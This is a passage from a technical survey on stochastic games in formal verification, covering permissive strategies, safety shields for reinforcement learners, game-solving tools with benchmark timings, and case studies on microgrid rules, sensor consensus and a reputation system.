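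In the workshop, with b = 0.8, allowing the short route would lower x(start) to 0.6 and violate (1), so the program forbids that route. With b = 0.6, the program allows both routes.

Constraints (5) to (7) are needed because of loops. At the door, constraint (3) for waiting reduces to x ≤ x, which any number satisfies. The variable α(s) must be 1 wherever x(s) is positive. In those states, β selects one successor for every allowed action, and (7) requires this successor to have a lower rank γ unless the action earns a reward. Waiting earns no reward and leads only back to the same state, which cannot have a lower rank than itself, so the program must forbid waiting or set x to 0.

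For randomised multi-strategies, the program would have to multiply unknown probabilities by unknown rewards, which would make it nonlinear. Dräger and colleagues restrict the probabilities to multiples of 1/M and represent the random choice with extra states. They prove that two allowed sets per state are enough.

### Hardness and running times

Finding a sound multi-strategy within a given penalty is NP-hard in all four variants, static or dynamic and deterministic or randomised. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which one packs items worth at least V without exceeding a total weight W. Each item becomes a state where forbidding the bad action incurs a penalty equal to the item's weight and adds the item's value to the guaranteed reward. The encoding has no opponent, so the problem is NP-hard even for MDPs, even though finding an optimal strategy for an MDP takes only polynomial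 time.

Dräger and colleagues implemented the method in PRISM-games and tried two commercial solvers, with a limit of five minutes. The table gives times in seconds with both of their optimisations switched on:

| Model | States | One optimal strategy | Multi-strategy, CPLEX | Multi-strategy, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sensor network | 1,240 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| futures investor | 21,593 | 2.20 | over 300 | 208.95 |
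| stock-monitoring app | 23,137 | 0.93 | 13.30 | 47.62 |
| cloud deployment | 34,953 | 0.10 | 25.37 | 4.73 |
| energy users (deviation at most 0.1) | 62,245 | 5.64 | 33.72 | 19.40 |
| team formation | 96,666 | 0.83 | 184.50 | 3.84 |

The number of states predicts these times poorly, because each controller action adds an integer variable and the solvers spend most of their time on those variables. The solvers improve their solutions as they run, so an engineer who stops one early still has a sound multi-strategy, though it may be stricter than necessary.

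Some of the strategies are surprisingly lenient. An investor who has to make at least 90% of the best guaranteed profit must buy shares at once, but may do anything after that. For the stock-monitoring app, the multi-strategy always allows at least two data sources, in case one fails. Randomisation helped in some models, such as the sensor network, where it reduced the penalty from 2 to 0.38 with a grid of M = 100. With the finer grid of M = 200, the solver had only reached 1.9 by the time limit.

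### Shields and the winning region

A shield enforces a safety requirement on another controller, usually a learning one, while it runs. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action if it is unacceptable. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, whereas a post-shield works with any algorithm. But replacing actions can bias learning, since the outcome may come from an action the learner did not choose.

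In a game without chance, a shield can be both safe and maximally permissive. The winning region W is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the bad states forever. The shield allows an action if the play stays in W whatever the environment does next. Every state in W has at least one such action, because otherwise the controller could not win from there, so a play that starts in W never leaves it and never reaches a bad state. The shield blocks only actions that can lead outside W, where the environment can force the play into a bad state, so no safe strategy would use them.

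The same shield works for probabilistic systems if the tolerated risk is exactly 0, since safety then depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. But it blocks every action with even a tiny chance of leading to a safety violation, which for many robots rules out most useful actions.

### How allowed risks add up

A less strict shield allows small risks. For each state and action, a program computes the probability of eventually reaching a bad state if the controller takes that action and then plays as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most a threshold δ.

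Suppose that a robot makes 50 decisions in a row, and that each time it can take a shortcut that causes a crash with probability 0.01. The alternative is slower but free of risk. With δ = 0.01, every shortcut passes the test. A robot that always takes it crashes with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Each test was correct under the assumption that the robot would play safely from then on, but a learner rewarded for speed does not play safely. A sound multi-strategy avoids this mistake because it bounds the risk of the whole run under every compliant strategy. If the total risk must be at most 0.1, it can allow the shortcut in only ten of the 50 states (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

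### Why no shield is both safe and maximally permissive

A shield is safe if every agent, once shielded, reaches a bad state with probability at most ν. It is maximally permissive if it never changes the behaviour of an agent that was already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both properties. This holds even for shields that use the whole history, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions.

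The proof for ν = 0.5 uses a robot that a fair coin sends to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always causes a crash. An agent that crashes in only one room has a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable. A maximally permissive shield must let both such agents act unchanged, so it has to allow the crash in each room. It then also allows an agent that crashes in both rooms, which has a risk of 1. In room 1, the shield can't distinguish this agent from the one that crashes only there, because they differ only in what they would have done in room 2.

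The bound concerns all possible runs together, but a shield observes only one run. Every MDP is also a stochastic game, so the theorem rules out such shields for games too.

Heck and colleagues then work out what is still possible:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all other runs. It adds up the extra risk on the present run, weighting each step by the probability of getting there, and permits only the safest actions once the sum would exceed ν minus the unavoidable risk. It never interferes with a safe agent. In the example it also lets the reckless agent crash every time, because each room alone uses up exactly 0.5.
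- A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on all other runs. It is safe, but it blocks the crash in both rooms. In the experiments it allowed no more than the zero-risk shield.
- A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further agent without becoming unsafe. Allowing the crash in room 1 and blocking it in room 2 gives one such shield, and the reverse gives another. The engineer has to decide which agents to favour.

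Saturated shields always exist, but no general algorithm computes one. Heck and colleagues approach such a shield step by step, starting with the strictest shield and going through a log of situations and choices. For each entry, a program computes the worst-case risk of also allowing that choice, and permits it only if the risk stays within ν. The order of the log matters because an early, useless permission can use up the risk allowance needed for a later, valuable one.

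The shield can also learn during operation, as long as it changes only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit a crash in room 1 on one possible run and a crash in room 2 on another that started with the same shield. Each permission might be within the allowed risk on its own, but together they could exceed it.

### What the new shields cost in freedom and time

Heck and colleagues tested four models with three kinds of agent and three risk limits each. The table shows the results for a greedy agent, trained without regard to safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the risk and the share of the agent's chosen actions that the shield allowed:

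| Model | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Per-action threshold | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor, 15 states | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 97% |
| power management, 797 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.097; 91% |
| drone delivery, 1,859 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| drone delivery, 87,000 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

In two of the models, the per-action threshold blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. In the largest model, the threshold was safe and allowed more than the shield built from a log, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand. The corridor agent was within the limit from the start, yet the shield built from a log blocked 3% of its actions. With a limit of 0.1 in the corridor, that shield allowed only 20% of actions. These percentages don't measure lost reward, which could be larger or smaller depending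 on which actions the shield blocks.

The computation is practical for models of this size. The zero-risk shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, and the shield that learns between runs handled 700 to 1,800. None of the shields needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. In most cases, about 40,000 construction steps brought permissiveness close to the highest level reached.

The guarantee assumes that the environment follows known probabilities. If the environment contains an adversary, the multi-strategies of Dräger and colleagues are the available way to bound the risk of a whole run. They ignore the run's history, which makes them stricter than necessary in some models. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, shields that ignored history were often much stricter than those that used it, although they did slightly better in the power management model.

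### Tempest and its shields from games

Tempest computes shields from turn-based stochastic games and is built on the model checker Storm (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021, *TEMPEST*). The user specifies in rPATL notation which coalition the shield controls. For each action, the tool computes the highest probability of staying safe for the next k steps. With an absolute threshold γ, the shield blocks actions whose probability is below γ. With a relative threshold λ, it blocks actions whose probability is below λ times that of the safest action in that state.

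Tempest also produces shields for long-run average costs. In a simulated street network, such a shield overrides a traffic-light controller when the cost of the waiting cars exceeds the cost of interfering. In a warehouse, a shield can send a robot on a detour when the cost of waiting for a blocked corridor to clear becomes too high.

The 2021 experiments covered warehouses with 5,184 to 186,624 states, with k = 14 and λ = 0.9. They measured only how long the synthesis took, not how often a shielded robot collided. For the traffic lights, Tempest was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier program. The setting λ = 0.9 is generous, because even where complete safety is possible, it allows an action that leads to a collision within 14 steps with probability 0.1.

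The original tool solved games by ordinary value iteration, which can stop too early and report a risk that is too low. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer added sound algorithms for games, based on the bounded value iteration of Kelmendi and colleagues. They also added a Python library, TempestPy, that connects the shields to common learning software. They write that the shield provably enforces the chosen threshold whatever the environment does. This is true for a threshold of 0 if the requirement has no time limit and the play starts in a state where zero risk is attainable. With a positive threshold, risks can add up as they did over the 50 shortcuts, because the tool still tests one action at a time. The sound algorithms make each risk figure correct but do not change this test. If no action in a state passes the test, the shield allows the least risky one, even if its risk is above the threshold.

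Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two small grid worlds and averaged each result over five runs. In the first, the floor was slippery, and on some tiles the agent slid towards lava with probability 0.1. Agents with shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 fell into the lava only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

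In the second grid world, the game allowed a patrolling opponent to move adversarially. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. Shielding raised the reward in this experiment because the agent no longer had to learn to evade the opponent by getting caught. Shielding could well lower the reward if the opponent were harmless and the building narrow, because the shield would block safe routes.

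### Templates for objectives that never end

A list of allowed actions is too crude for some objectives. For example, a robot that has to keep returning to its charger can safely take any single detour, but fails if it never stops taking them. Strategy templates add rules about long-run behavior. Templates for turn-based games use three kinds of rule: never take a given action; take it only finitely often; and if the play keeps returning to certain states, keep taking some action from a given group. Later work extended templates to turn-based stochastic games in which the controller has to win with probability 1.

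In *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026) extend these templates to concurrent games. In their example, two robots on a ring of four cells simultaneously choose to move clockwise or anticlockwise, and the controlled robot must reach a green cell alone. If it always moves the same way from a given configuration, the other robot can follow it for ever. The template therefore requires a positive probability for both directions, but only in one of the two configurations where this matters. It does not prescribe the probabilities, so if the controlled robot notices that the other usually turns clockwise, it can adjust them to reach the cell sooner. It still succeeds with probability 1 if the other robot's behaviour changes.

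The template must also express "only finitely often" in terms of probabilities, so it bounds the sum of the action's probabilities over the whole play. For example, a robot could take the action with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on.

The guarantee holds against every strategy of the opponent. However, the games have no random transitions, and the theory covers only objectives that the controller can achieve with probability 1. Engineers can combine templates for different objectives by imposing all the rules together. This fails if the rules conflict, for instance when the robot must keep taking an action that it may use only finitely often. Anand and colleagues report that such conflicts were rare in their benchmarks. In their proof-of-concept experiment on adapting to an opponent, they assumed that the opponent draws its actions from a fixed distribution.

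### Contracts between several shielded learners

A single shield for many agents needs a model of all of them together, which soon becomes too large. Pranger and Könighofer describe work by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2025) that avoids this with the assume-guarantee reasoning of the previous section. Each agent gets its own shield, which guarantees a property of that agent's behavior and may assume the properties that the other shields guarantee.

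In a line of ten vehicles, suppose that none may brake harder than a fixed limit. Each follower's shield must then keep enough distance for the hardest braking allowed to the vehicle in front, whatever that vehicle has learned to do, so the shield's model contains only those two vehicles. To avoid circular reasoning, each vehicle must be able to stay within the limit without relying on the one behind it. The guarantee also depends on every vehicle having a working shield. If a person drives the first vehicle, the engineer must show that it physically cannot brake harder than the limit.

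### If the model is wrong

The usual objection to shields is that they are only as good as their models, and this is true of their guarantees. Heck and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the MDP, but a small error in a probability can greatly change the risk over a long run. If each shortcut in the earlier example has a risk of 0.01 but the model uses 0.001, the predicted risk over 50 shortcuts is about 0.05, while the actual risk is about 0.39. The experiments do not show how shields perform with inaccurate models, because TempestPy's models were generated from the test environments themselves, and Heck and colleagues evaluated their shields on the same models they used to build them.

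Still, a shield needs a much less detailed model than a complete controller does. The model can omit rewards and anything else that doesn't affect safety, and it can replace unknown probabilities with adversarial choices. A zero-risk shield does not depend on the exact probabilities. It fails only if the model omits something that can happen or if the software identifies the current state incorrectly. The second error is easy to overlook. TempestPy users normally have to write a function that translates the learner's observations into model states, and a mistake in that function makes the shield look up the wrong row of its table.

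Learning without a model is hardly safer, given how the unshielded agents performed in both grid worlds. Some researchers let the system learn the safety model while it operates. Heck and colleagues say their shields could use such a model and keep a provable guarantee if the model's accuracy were also formally guaranteed. Until then, engineers can run a simple check by testing the shielded controller in a simulator whose probabilities differ from the model's by as much as they consider plausible, and counting the violations.

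## Software tools and their measured limits

PRISM-games, the solver with the widest range of models and properties, reads a text description of a game and an rPATL property, builds the states, and computes the value and a strategy. The workshop game looks like this:

```
smg

player robot
  [long], [short], [stay]
endplayer

player worker
  [clear], [block]
endplayer

module workshop
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 start, 1 aisle, 2 delivered, 3 failed
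  [long]   s=0  -> 0.85:(s'=2) + 0.15:(s'=3);
  [short]  s=0  -> (s'=1);
  [clear]  s=1  -> 0.99:(s'=2) + 0.01:(s'=3);
  [block]  s=1  -> 0.6:(s'=2) + 0.4:(s'=3);
  [stay]   s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "delivered" = (s=2);
```

The word "smg" marks a turn-based game. A module describes one component by its variables and commands. Each command has an action name, a condition and, after the arrow, the possible updates with their probabilities. In an update, s' is the new value of s. The player blocks assign each action to a player. For the property `<<robot>> Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]`, the program returns 0.85 and a strategy that picks "long" in state 0.

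Larger models have several modules running in parallel. In a concurrent game, a command can name a pair of actions. Parker uses this to model a radio channel where a message is more likely to fail if both users transmit at once. He describes the language as simple and low-level, with few data types and no functions, though there are translators from more expressive languages.

### What each version added

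The original 2012 program handled turn-based games and rPATL. Version 2.0 added multiple objectives but still handled only turn-based games. In 2020, version 3.0 added concurrent games, Nash equilibria and turn-based timed games, in which clocks measure how long the system spends in a state. Parker and the other developers list 3.0 as the newest version on the tool's website and keep the compositional features in a separate branch.

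Later extensions added storage by decision diagrams and support for correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal coordinates the players. According to Parker, the program finds correlated equilibria 4 to 20 times faster than Nash equilibria.

### Other programs that solve games

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork et al., 2024) compares the maintained solvers as part of a friendly 2023 competition. The Partial Exploration Tool (PET) had only recently gained support for games. *Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) describes PET 2.0, which also covers long-run averages.

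| Program | Games and objectives | Method | Proven error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-games | turn-based, concurrent and timed; rPATL, several objectives, equilibria | value iteration | no |
| research extension of PRISM-games | turn-based; reachability | bounded and optimistic value iteration, widest paths | yes |
| Tempest | turn-based; reachability, long-run averages | value iteration | not in the versions measured here; sound algorithms added in 2026 |
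| PET 2.0 | turn-based; reachability, safety, long-run averages | bounded value iteration | yes |

All four read the PRISM-games language, so an engineer can run the same turn-based model through several of them. A fifth program, EPMC, also handles parity games and properties about what players know, but the competition did not time it.

### Three algorithms compared in 2020

In *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games (Full Version)*, Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2020) added bounded value iteration, strategy iteration and quadratic programming to PRISM-games 3.0. They ran all three on a 3.6 GHz server with 64 GB of memory and limited each game to 15 minutes. They took games from the PRISM-games distribution and built others by hand to be difficult.

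Quadratic programming turns the whole game into one optimisation problem. For the workshop, it minimises

(V(start) − 0.85) · (V(start) − V(aisle)) + (V(aisle) − 0.99) · (V(aisle) − 0.6),

where V(start) must be at least as large as the value of each of the robot's actions, and V(aisle) no larger than the value of each of the worker's. Neither product can then be negative. The sum is 0 only at the true values, 0.85 and 0.6.

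Condon's original version of this method finished on only 3 of 34 case studies. It needs a game that is certain to end, so the standard conversion adds a tiny probability of stopping to every action. That probability must be below (1/4)ⁿ for n states, so at 27 states it is smaller than the precision of ordinary computer numbers. After Křetínský and colleagues removed the need for the conversion, the best version solved 23 case studies.

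The table gives the time in seconds for each method's fastest listed variant. A dash means no variant produced a correct result in time.

| Game | States | Relevant end components | Value iteration | Strategy iteration | Quadratic or higher-order program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robot in a hallway | 400,000 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| grid pursuit, variant 1 | 106,524 | 0 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
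| grid pursuit, variant 2 | 106,524 | 6 | 70 | 77 | – |
| larger grid, variant 2 | 480,464 | 6 | – | 825 | – |
| one large end component | 20,003 | 1 | 226 | – | – |
| chain of small end components | 3,002 | 1,000 | 151 | 3 | 4 |
| slow chain | 61 | 0 | – | – | under 1 |

The two variants of the smaller grid have the same number of states, but one took at least 70 times as long as the other. Value iteration could not finish the slow chain, even though it has only 61 states and no choices. Strategy iteration also failed, because this implementation used value iteration to evaluate each strategy. Quadratic programming solved the chain, but when each part had one more state, it returned a wrong answer because of rounding.

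Value iteration and strategy iteration performed about equally well on most of the games. Quadratic programming was much less predictable, and its success depended heavily on which commercial solver it used. On one version of the quadratic program, Gurobi solved 19 case studies and CPLEX only 7.

### Storing states as decision diagrams

An explicit engine stores every state and transition separately. A symbolic engine encodes each state as a string of bits and stores the transition probabilities in a decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time. Identical parts of the graph appear only once, so a model with a regular structure can take up very little memory.

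Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, compared the two kinds of engine within PRISM-games, on a 2.1 GHz processor with up to 16 GB of memory for the program. Each pair of figures gives the symbolic engine first:

| Game | States | Diagram nodes | Building, seconds | Solving, seconds | Strategy, MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
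| futures investors | 4,058,751 | 12,913 | 0.1 / 48.5 | 16.2 / 255.5 | 0.3 / 15.5 |
| human-robot navigation | 8,732,493 | 67,735 | 2.7 / 10,010 | 62.1 / 323.1 | 4.6 / 33.3 |
| human-robot navigation | 17,052,941 | 118,262 | 4.8 / out of memory | 169.3 / – | 8.7 / – |
| task scheduling | 9,623,138 | 39,349 | 4.6 / 169.2 | 6,636 / 1,934 | not measured |

For the middle-sized navigation game, the explicit engine spent almost three hours listing the states and about five minutes solving the game. The symbolic engine did both in just over a minute.

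The diagram-based method was slower on task scheduling, where solving took nearly two hours, compared with 32 minutes for the alternative. The transitions of that game fit into a small diagram, but value iteration also has to store a number for every state. Most of those numbers probably differed, so the diagram that held them had few identical parts to share.

Both engines used the usual stopping rule, so none of these results has a proven error bound.

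### The 2023 competition

The competition gave every solver one core of a desktop processor, 8 GB of memory and ten minutes, which had to cover both building and solving the game. The task was turn-based reachability, the only problem that all the timed solvers supported. Times are in seconds, and a dash means that the solver ran out of time or memory:

| Game | States | PRISM-games, explicit | PRISM-games, symbolic | Tempest | PET |
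|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid pursuit | 1,436,404 | – | 240.8 | 12.9 | 57.5 |
| robot in a hallway | 2,025,000 | 50.1 | 4.0 | 101.3 | 39.6 |
| futures investors | 4,058,751 | 167.7 | 19.2 | 39.7 | 152.6 |
| futures investors | 14,569,251 | – | 62.8 | 171.2 | – |
| human-robot navigation | 17,052,941 | – | 110.8 | – | – |
| one large end component | 50,003 | 290.4 | 45.8 | 12.7 | 82.9 |
| many end components | 75,002 | – | – | 98.6 | – |

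Only the results in PET's column are guaranteed, with an error of at most one in a million. The largest game solved with that guarantee had about 4 million states, compared with 17 million without it. The research extension of PRISM-games, which gives the same guarantee, also solved the 4-million-state game, but more slowly than PET.

One of the extension's methods uses the same algorithm as PET. On the game with one large end component, PET finished in 83 seconds and the extension's version did not finish. Both programs are written in Java and use the same code to build the game, so Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the difference in speed entirely to engineering.

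### Wrong answers and partial exploration

Meggendorfer and Weininger had reference results for 13 of the games they gave Tempest, and it returned a wrong answer on 6 of them, including 0.0003 instead of 0.481 in one case. PRISM-games also gave several wrong answers, while PET's were all within the permitted error. Some of the test games were built by hand to expose such mistakes, so 6 in 13 does not estimate how often a typical user would get a wrong result. The wrong answers do show that the early stopping described in the section on value iteration happens in software that people use.

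On the instances that both tools solved, Tempest took about 40% as long as PET on average, probably in part because it is written in C++. But PET finished 13 instances on which Tempest exceeded the one-minute limit, and the reverse happened only once.

PET also has a mode based on simulated plays, which can leave most of a game unbuilt. Meggendorfer and Weininger give the example of a device choosing an address in a nearly empty network. Ten collisions in a row are so unlikely that what the device does next hardly affects the result. This mode was sometimes ten times faster than building the whole game and sometimes ten times slower. In the 2020 study, Křetínský and colleagues found a similar method faster on only one game, but they suspected that their older implementation was partly to blame.

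### Slow loops and simultaneous moves

Azeem and colleagues report that their 2025 prototype of sound value iteration needed 2 rounds on a small game with a slow loop, while bounded value iteration needed 685. Across their benchmarks, the two methods needed similar numbers of rounds. Each round of sound value iteration also involves more work, so fewer rounds do not necessarily mean less time.

Running 100 rounds of value iteration on a concurrent game with 3 million states can require solving 300 million matrix games. In June 2024 Parker called solving these matrix games the main bottleneck and put the practical limit for concurrent games at about 3 million states. He described turn-based games with 10 million states as easily solvable. For equilibria between two coalitions, he put the limit at about 2 million states. With more coalitions, the program has to solve nonlinear problems and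 can handle only smaller games. These figures are rough guides because he gives no running times or memory use.

### What makes a game expensive

The number of states mainly determines how much memory an explicit engine needs and how long it takes to build the game, but it predicts solving time poorly. In the competition's results table, three of the four solvers have a dash for a game with 75,002 states, although all three handled a game with more than 4 million.

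End components are often the reason, but their size and arrangement also matter. Quadratic programming handled 1,000 components of three states each but failed on a single component of 201 states, because the number of constraints grows exponentially with component size. Slow loops are the other main cause, and they can be absent from the model's statistics, as in the 61-state chain.

Extra actions add fairly little computation in a turn-based game, where each adds one more average to compare, but in a concurrent game they enlarge every matrix.

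Several reductions help:

- **Graph search before value iteration.** The program finds the states whose value is exactly 0 or 1 and leaves them out of the numerical work. This can itself be slow. On the grid pursuit with 1.4 million states, the explicit engine of PRISM-games spent 1,145 of 1,155 seconds on it in 2022.
- **Merging.** PET merges the states of an end component when one player controls it completely, as in an MDP.
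- **Less frequent deflation.** Křetínský and colleagues lowered the upper estimates in end components only every 100 rounds, which saved time.
- **Solving in order.** If the play can never return to one part of the game after leaving it, the program can solve the later part first. With exact strategy iteration, this made the chain of 1,000 components solvable in 3 seconds. With value iteration it backfired: on a chain of 100 components, the time rose from 2 seconds to more than 15 minutes, probably because small errors in the later components slowed down the earlier ones.

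### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

The competition used 16 games from six families, two of which were artificial. The other four families were also in the 2022 comparison, and the grid, hallway and investor games were in the 2020 one. Some of the remaining test games are existing games with an end component added to the front. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Random games would be easy to generate in large numbers, but most would lack the regular structure that keeps decision diagrams small, and they might not have the loops found in real systems.

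To keep their experiments manageable, Meggendorfer and Weininger removed the standard MDPs and Markov chains that every method they tried solved in under a second or that none solved in 30 seconds, so their averages are weak evidence of how the methods perform on very large models.

Times from different studies are not comparable either. The explicit engine of PRISM-games took about 1,740 seconds on the navigation game with 2.6 million states in the 2022 study and 544 seconds in the competition. Even minor settings can affect run times. Meggendorfer and Weininger made PET up to 33% faster on some models by changing how Java frees unused memory. Restricting one engine of Storm to a single core slowed it more than thirtyfold until they adjusted its settings.

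For a new model, a small trial is more informative than any of these tables. An engineer can shrink the model, run it in PET and both engines of PRISM-games, then gradually enlarge it to see how time and memory grow. If PET's guaranteed answer on the small version differs from those of the faster PRISM-games engines, their results on the full version need an independent check.

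## Case studies of energy, security and network protocols

A protocol that works well when everyone follows its rules can fail when some participants profit from breaking them. To test for this, an engineer can model the participants as players in a game and compute what one player or a coalition can guarantee by breaking the rules. Current solvers can do this for a handful of participants.

### A rule for sharing electricity

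A microgrid is a neighbourhood that covers its demand for electricity from local sources such as wind and solar power. It works best if the households do not all use power at the same time. In 2011 Hildmann and Saffre proposed a simple rule for this. Chen and colleagues modelled it as a turn-based game with one player per household, covering three days of 16 steps each. Each step works as follows:

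1. A distribution manager contacts one household at random.
2. If that household has nothing running, it may have a new task. The probability follows a daily demand curve. In the code published with PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management*, it ranges from 0.27 in the early morning to 0.91 in the evening.
3. If no other household has a task running, the household starts its own. Otherwise it starts the task only with an agreed probability, Pstart, and drops it if the draw goes the other way.
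4. A new task runs for one to four steps, with equal probability.

When k tasks are running, each costs k units per step, so the total cost is k². A household's value for a step is 1/k if its own task is running and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues first assumed that every household obeys the rule and looked for the Pstart that is best for the whole group, to the nearest 0.05. The table combines their results with the model sizes and checking times from PRISM:

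| Households | Best Pstart | States | Checking time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 5,302 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 33,528 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 178,272 | 16.6 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 743,904 | 69.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2,384,369 | 232.1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 6,241,312 | 749.6 |

The model with seven households took about 20 GB of memory, which is why the study stopped there.

### The incentive to ignore the rule

Chen and colleagues then let the households start tasks whatever the price. For a single household, they checked the property

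`<<p1>> R{"value1"}max=? [ F time=max_time ]`,

which gives the highest expected total value that household 1 can guarantee over the three days. For larger coalitions, they divided the result by the number of members.

A household can gain in a single step by ignoring the rule. Suppose there are three households, one neighbour's task is running, and household 1 has a new task. If household 1 obeys, it starts the task with probability 0.8, so its expected value in the next step is 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 if it ignores the rule. The second task raises the total cost from 1 to 4, but household 1 pays only 2 of the 4, and its neighbour's bill doubles.

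Over the three days, individuals and small coalitions could guarantee more per household than any larger coalition. In a talk on the work, Chen and colleagues called this a "strong incentive to deviate". They published the values only as graphs, so there are no exact figures for the gain.

The comparison between coalition sizes also has a flaw. The article defines a coalition's reward as the sum of its members' values, but the published code counts 1/k only once per coalition, however many of its members have tasks running. If two households both run a task, each scores 1/2 alone, but as a coalition they score 1/2 together, or 1/4 each. Smaller coalitions therefore score higher per household even when nobody behaves differently. With two households, for example, Pstart is 1, so obeying the rule is the same as ignoring it, yet a single household would still score more than half the pair's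 total. The incentive does not depend on this flaw, as the single step shows, but the graphs probably exaggerate its size.

### Letting the manager cancel tasks

Chen and colleagues repair the rule by letting the manager cancel one task per step whenever two or more are running. In the new graph, full cooperation gives the best result per household, and small coalitions can no longer guarantee more by deviating. The scoring still favours small coalitions, so in one respect this result is stronger than it looks.

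It is weaker in another respect, because the property treats the manager as an opponent of the coalition. For a single household, it therefore assumes that the manager always cancels the task whose loss hurts that household most. In the code, the manager can do this before the task earns anything, which reduces the 0.5 in the example to 0. A household that obeyed the rule and happened to start a task would be just as exposed, but according to PRISM's guide to the files, the line for obedient households comes from a model without cancelling.

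The analysis therefore shows that a household isn't guaranteed to gain by deviating, but it doesn't show that a household does better by obeying under the same manager. To test that, an engineer would have to fix a rule for cancelling tasks and compare obedient and disobedient households under it. The rule would also have to detect cheating from repeated behaviour, since an honest household may start a task at a high price 80% of the time.

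### Why the original simulations missed the flaw

Hildmann and Saffre had simulated the rule with up to 100,000 households, all using fixed strategies. If every household obeys the rule, the model is a Markov chain, which has random events but no decisions. It can show how much the rule reduces peak demand, but not whether any household would want to break the rule, because households in the model have no way to do so.

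An MDP would have been enough to calculate how much one household gains when it is free to choose and the others obey, because there is only one decision maker. The game also covers neighbours who break the rule themselves, and it lets the engineer compare coalitions without building a new model for each.

### Sensors that have to agree

In a second study, Chen and colleagues analysed an algorithm for a network of sensors that must agree on the best of several targets, such as possible locations of an intruder. They modelled three to five sensors and three targets with qualities 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each sensor has a preferred target and a confidence level of 1 or 2. When sensor i compares notes with sensor j and they disagree, i adopts j's target with probability

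Qⱼ · cⱼ^γ / (Qⱼ · cⱼ^γ + Qᵢ · cᵢ^γ),

where Q is the quality of a sensor's preferred target, c is its confidence, and γ sets how much confidence counts. Otherwise j adopts i's target.

Earlier simulations had found that a larger γ makes the sensors agree sooner. Chen and colleagues found that a larger γ increases the expected time until all the sensors choose the best target. Both results can be right, because the sensors can agree quickly on the wrong target. If a sensor that prefers the best target with confidence 1 meets one that prefers the middle target with confidence 2, the first gives up the best target with probability 1/3 for γ = 0, 1/2 for γ = 1 and 2/3 for γ = 2. A model without opponents could also have produced this finding, since it came from measuring the time to agree on the best target rather than on any target.

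The researchers needed a game to model faulty sensors. The working sensors formed a coalition, and the faulty ones acted as its adversary. One faulty sensor had little effect on the network's ability to recover from a bad choice, but faults in more than half of the sensors had a large effect. These figures are upper bounds, because the working sensors' strategy in the model can depend on which sensors are faulty.

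When the researchers added an energy limit, a coalition of one sensor recovered better than any larger one. They concluded that small coalitions can use resources more efficiently. But every coalition had the same limit, which covered only its own members' energy, so larger coalitions had less energy per sensor.

### A reputation system that gives services away

The most concrete attack comes from a network in which users provide services to each other, such as a connection to the internet. Šimaitis modelled three providers and one customer. Each provider keeps a trust score for the customer from 0 to 10, starting at 5, which rises by 1 after a payment and falls after a missed one. A provider accepts a request if

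α · (its own score) + (1 − α) · (the other providers' average score) ≥ 5.

He computed how many of 20 services the customer could obtain without paying:

| α | Penalty for not paying | Unpaid services out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | 14 |
| 0.8 | 1 point | 11 |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 8 |
| 0.8 | score reset to 0 | 3 |

With α = 0.5, every service from the twelfth on was free. A customer can build up trust with some providers and then exploit another. Even when that provider's own score is 0, the others' recommendations can contribute 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is just enough. With α = 0.8 they contribute at most 2. An engineer can check by hand whether recommendations alone are enough in a network of any size, although with more providers the customer has to pay for more services first.

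The solver also found a loophole in the prices, which fall as trust rises. By paying one provider and exploiting the others, the customer could get four services for a total of 4 units, the same as for two. Šimaitis then let the providers choose when to share their scores and had the solver compute their best strategy, in which a provider shares its score only if it trusts the customer less than the others do. With this rule, four services cost 7 units and eleven cost 13 instead of 11.

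### Attackers and investors who move simultaneously

Kwiatkowska and colleagues used concurrent games to model protocols in which it matters that players' current choices are hidden from each other. The table gives the largest version of each model and the total time for building and solving it. Some players represent only a clock or other parts of the system.

| Study | Players | Simultaneous choices | What the program computes | States | Seconds |
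|---|---|---|---|---|---|
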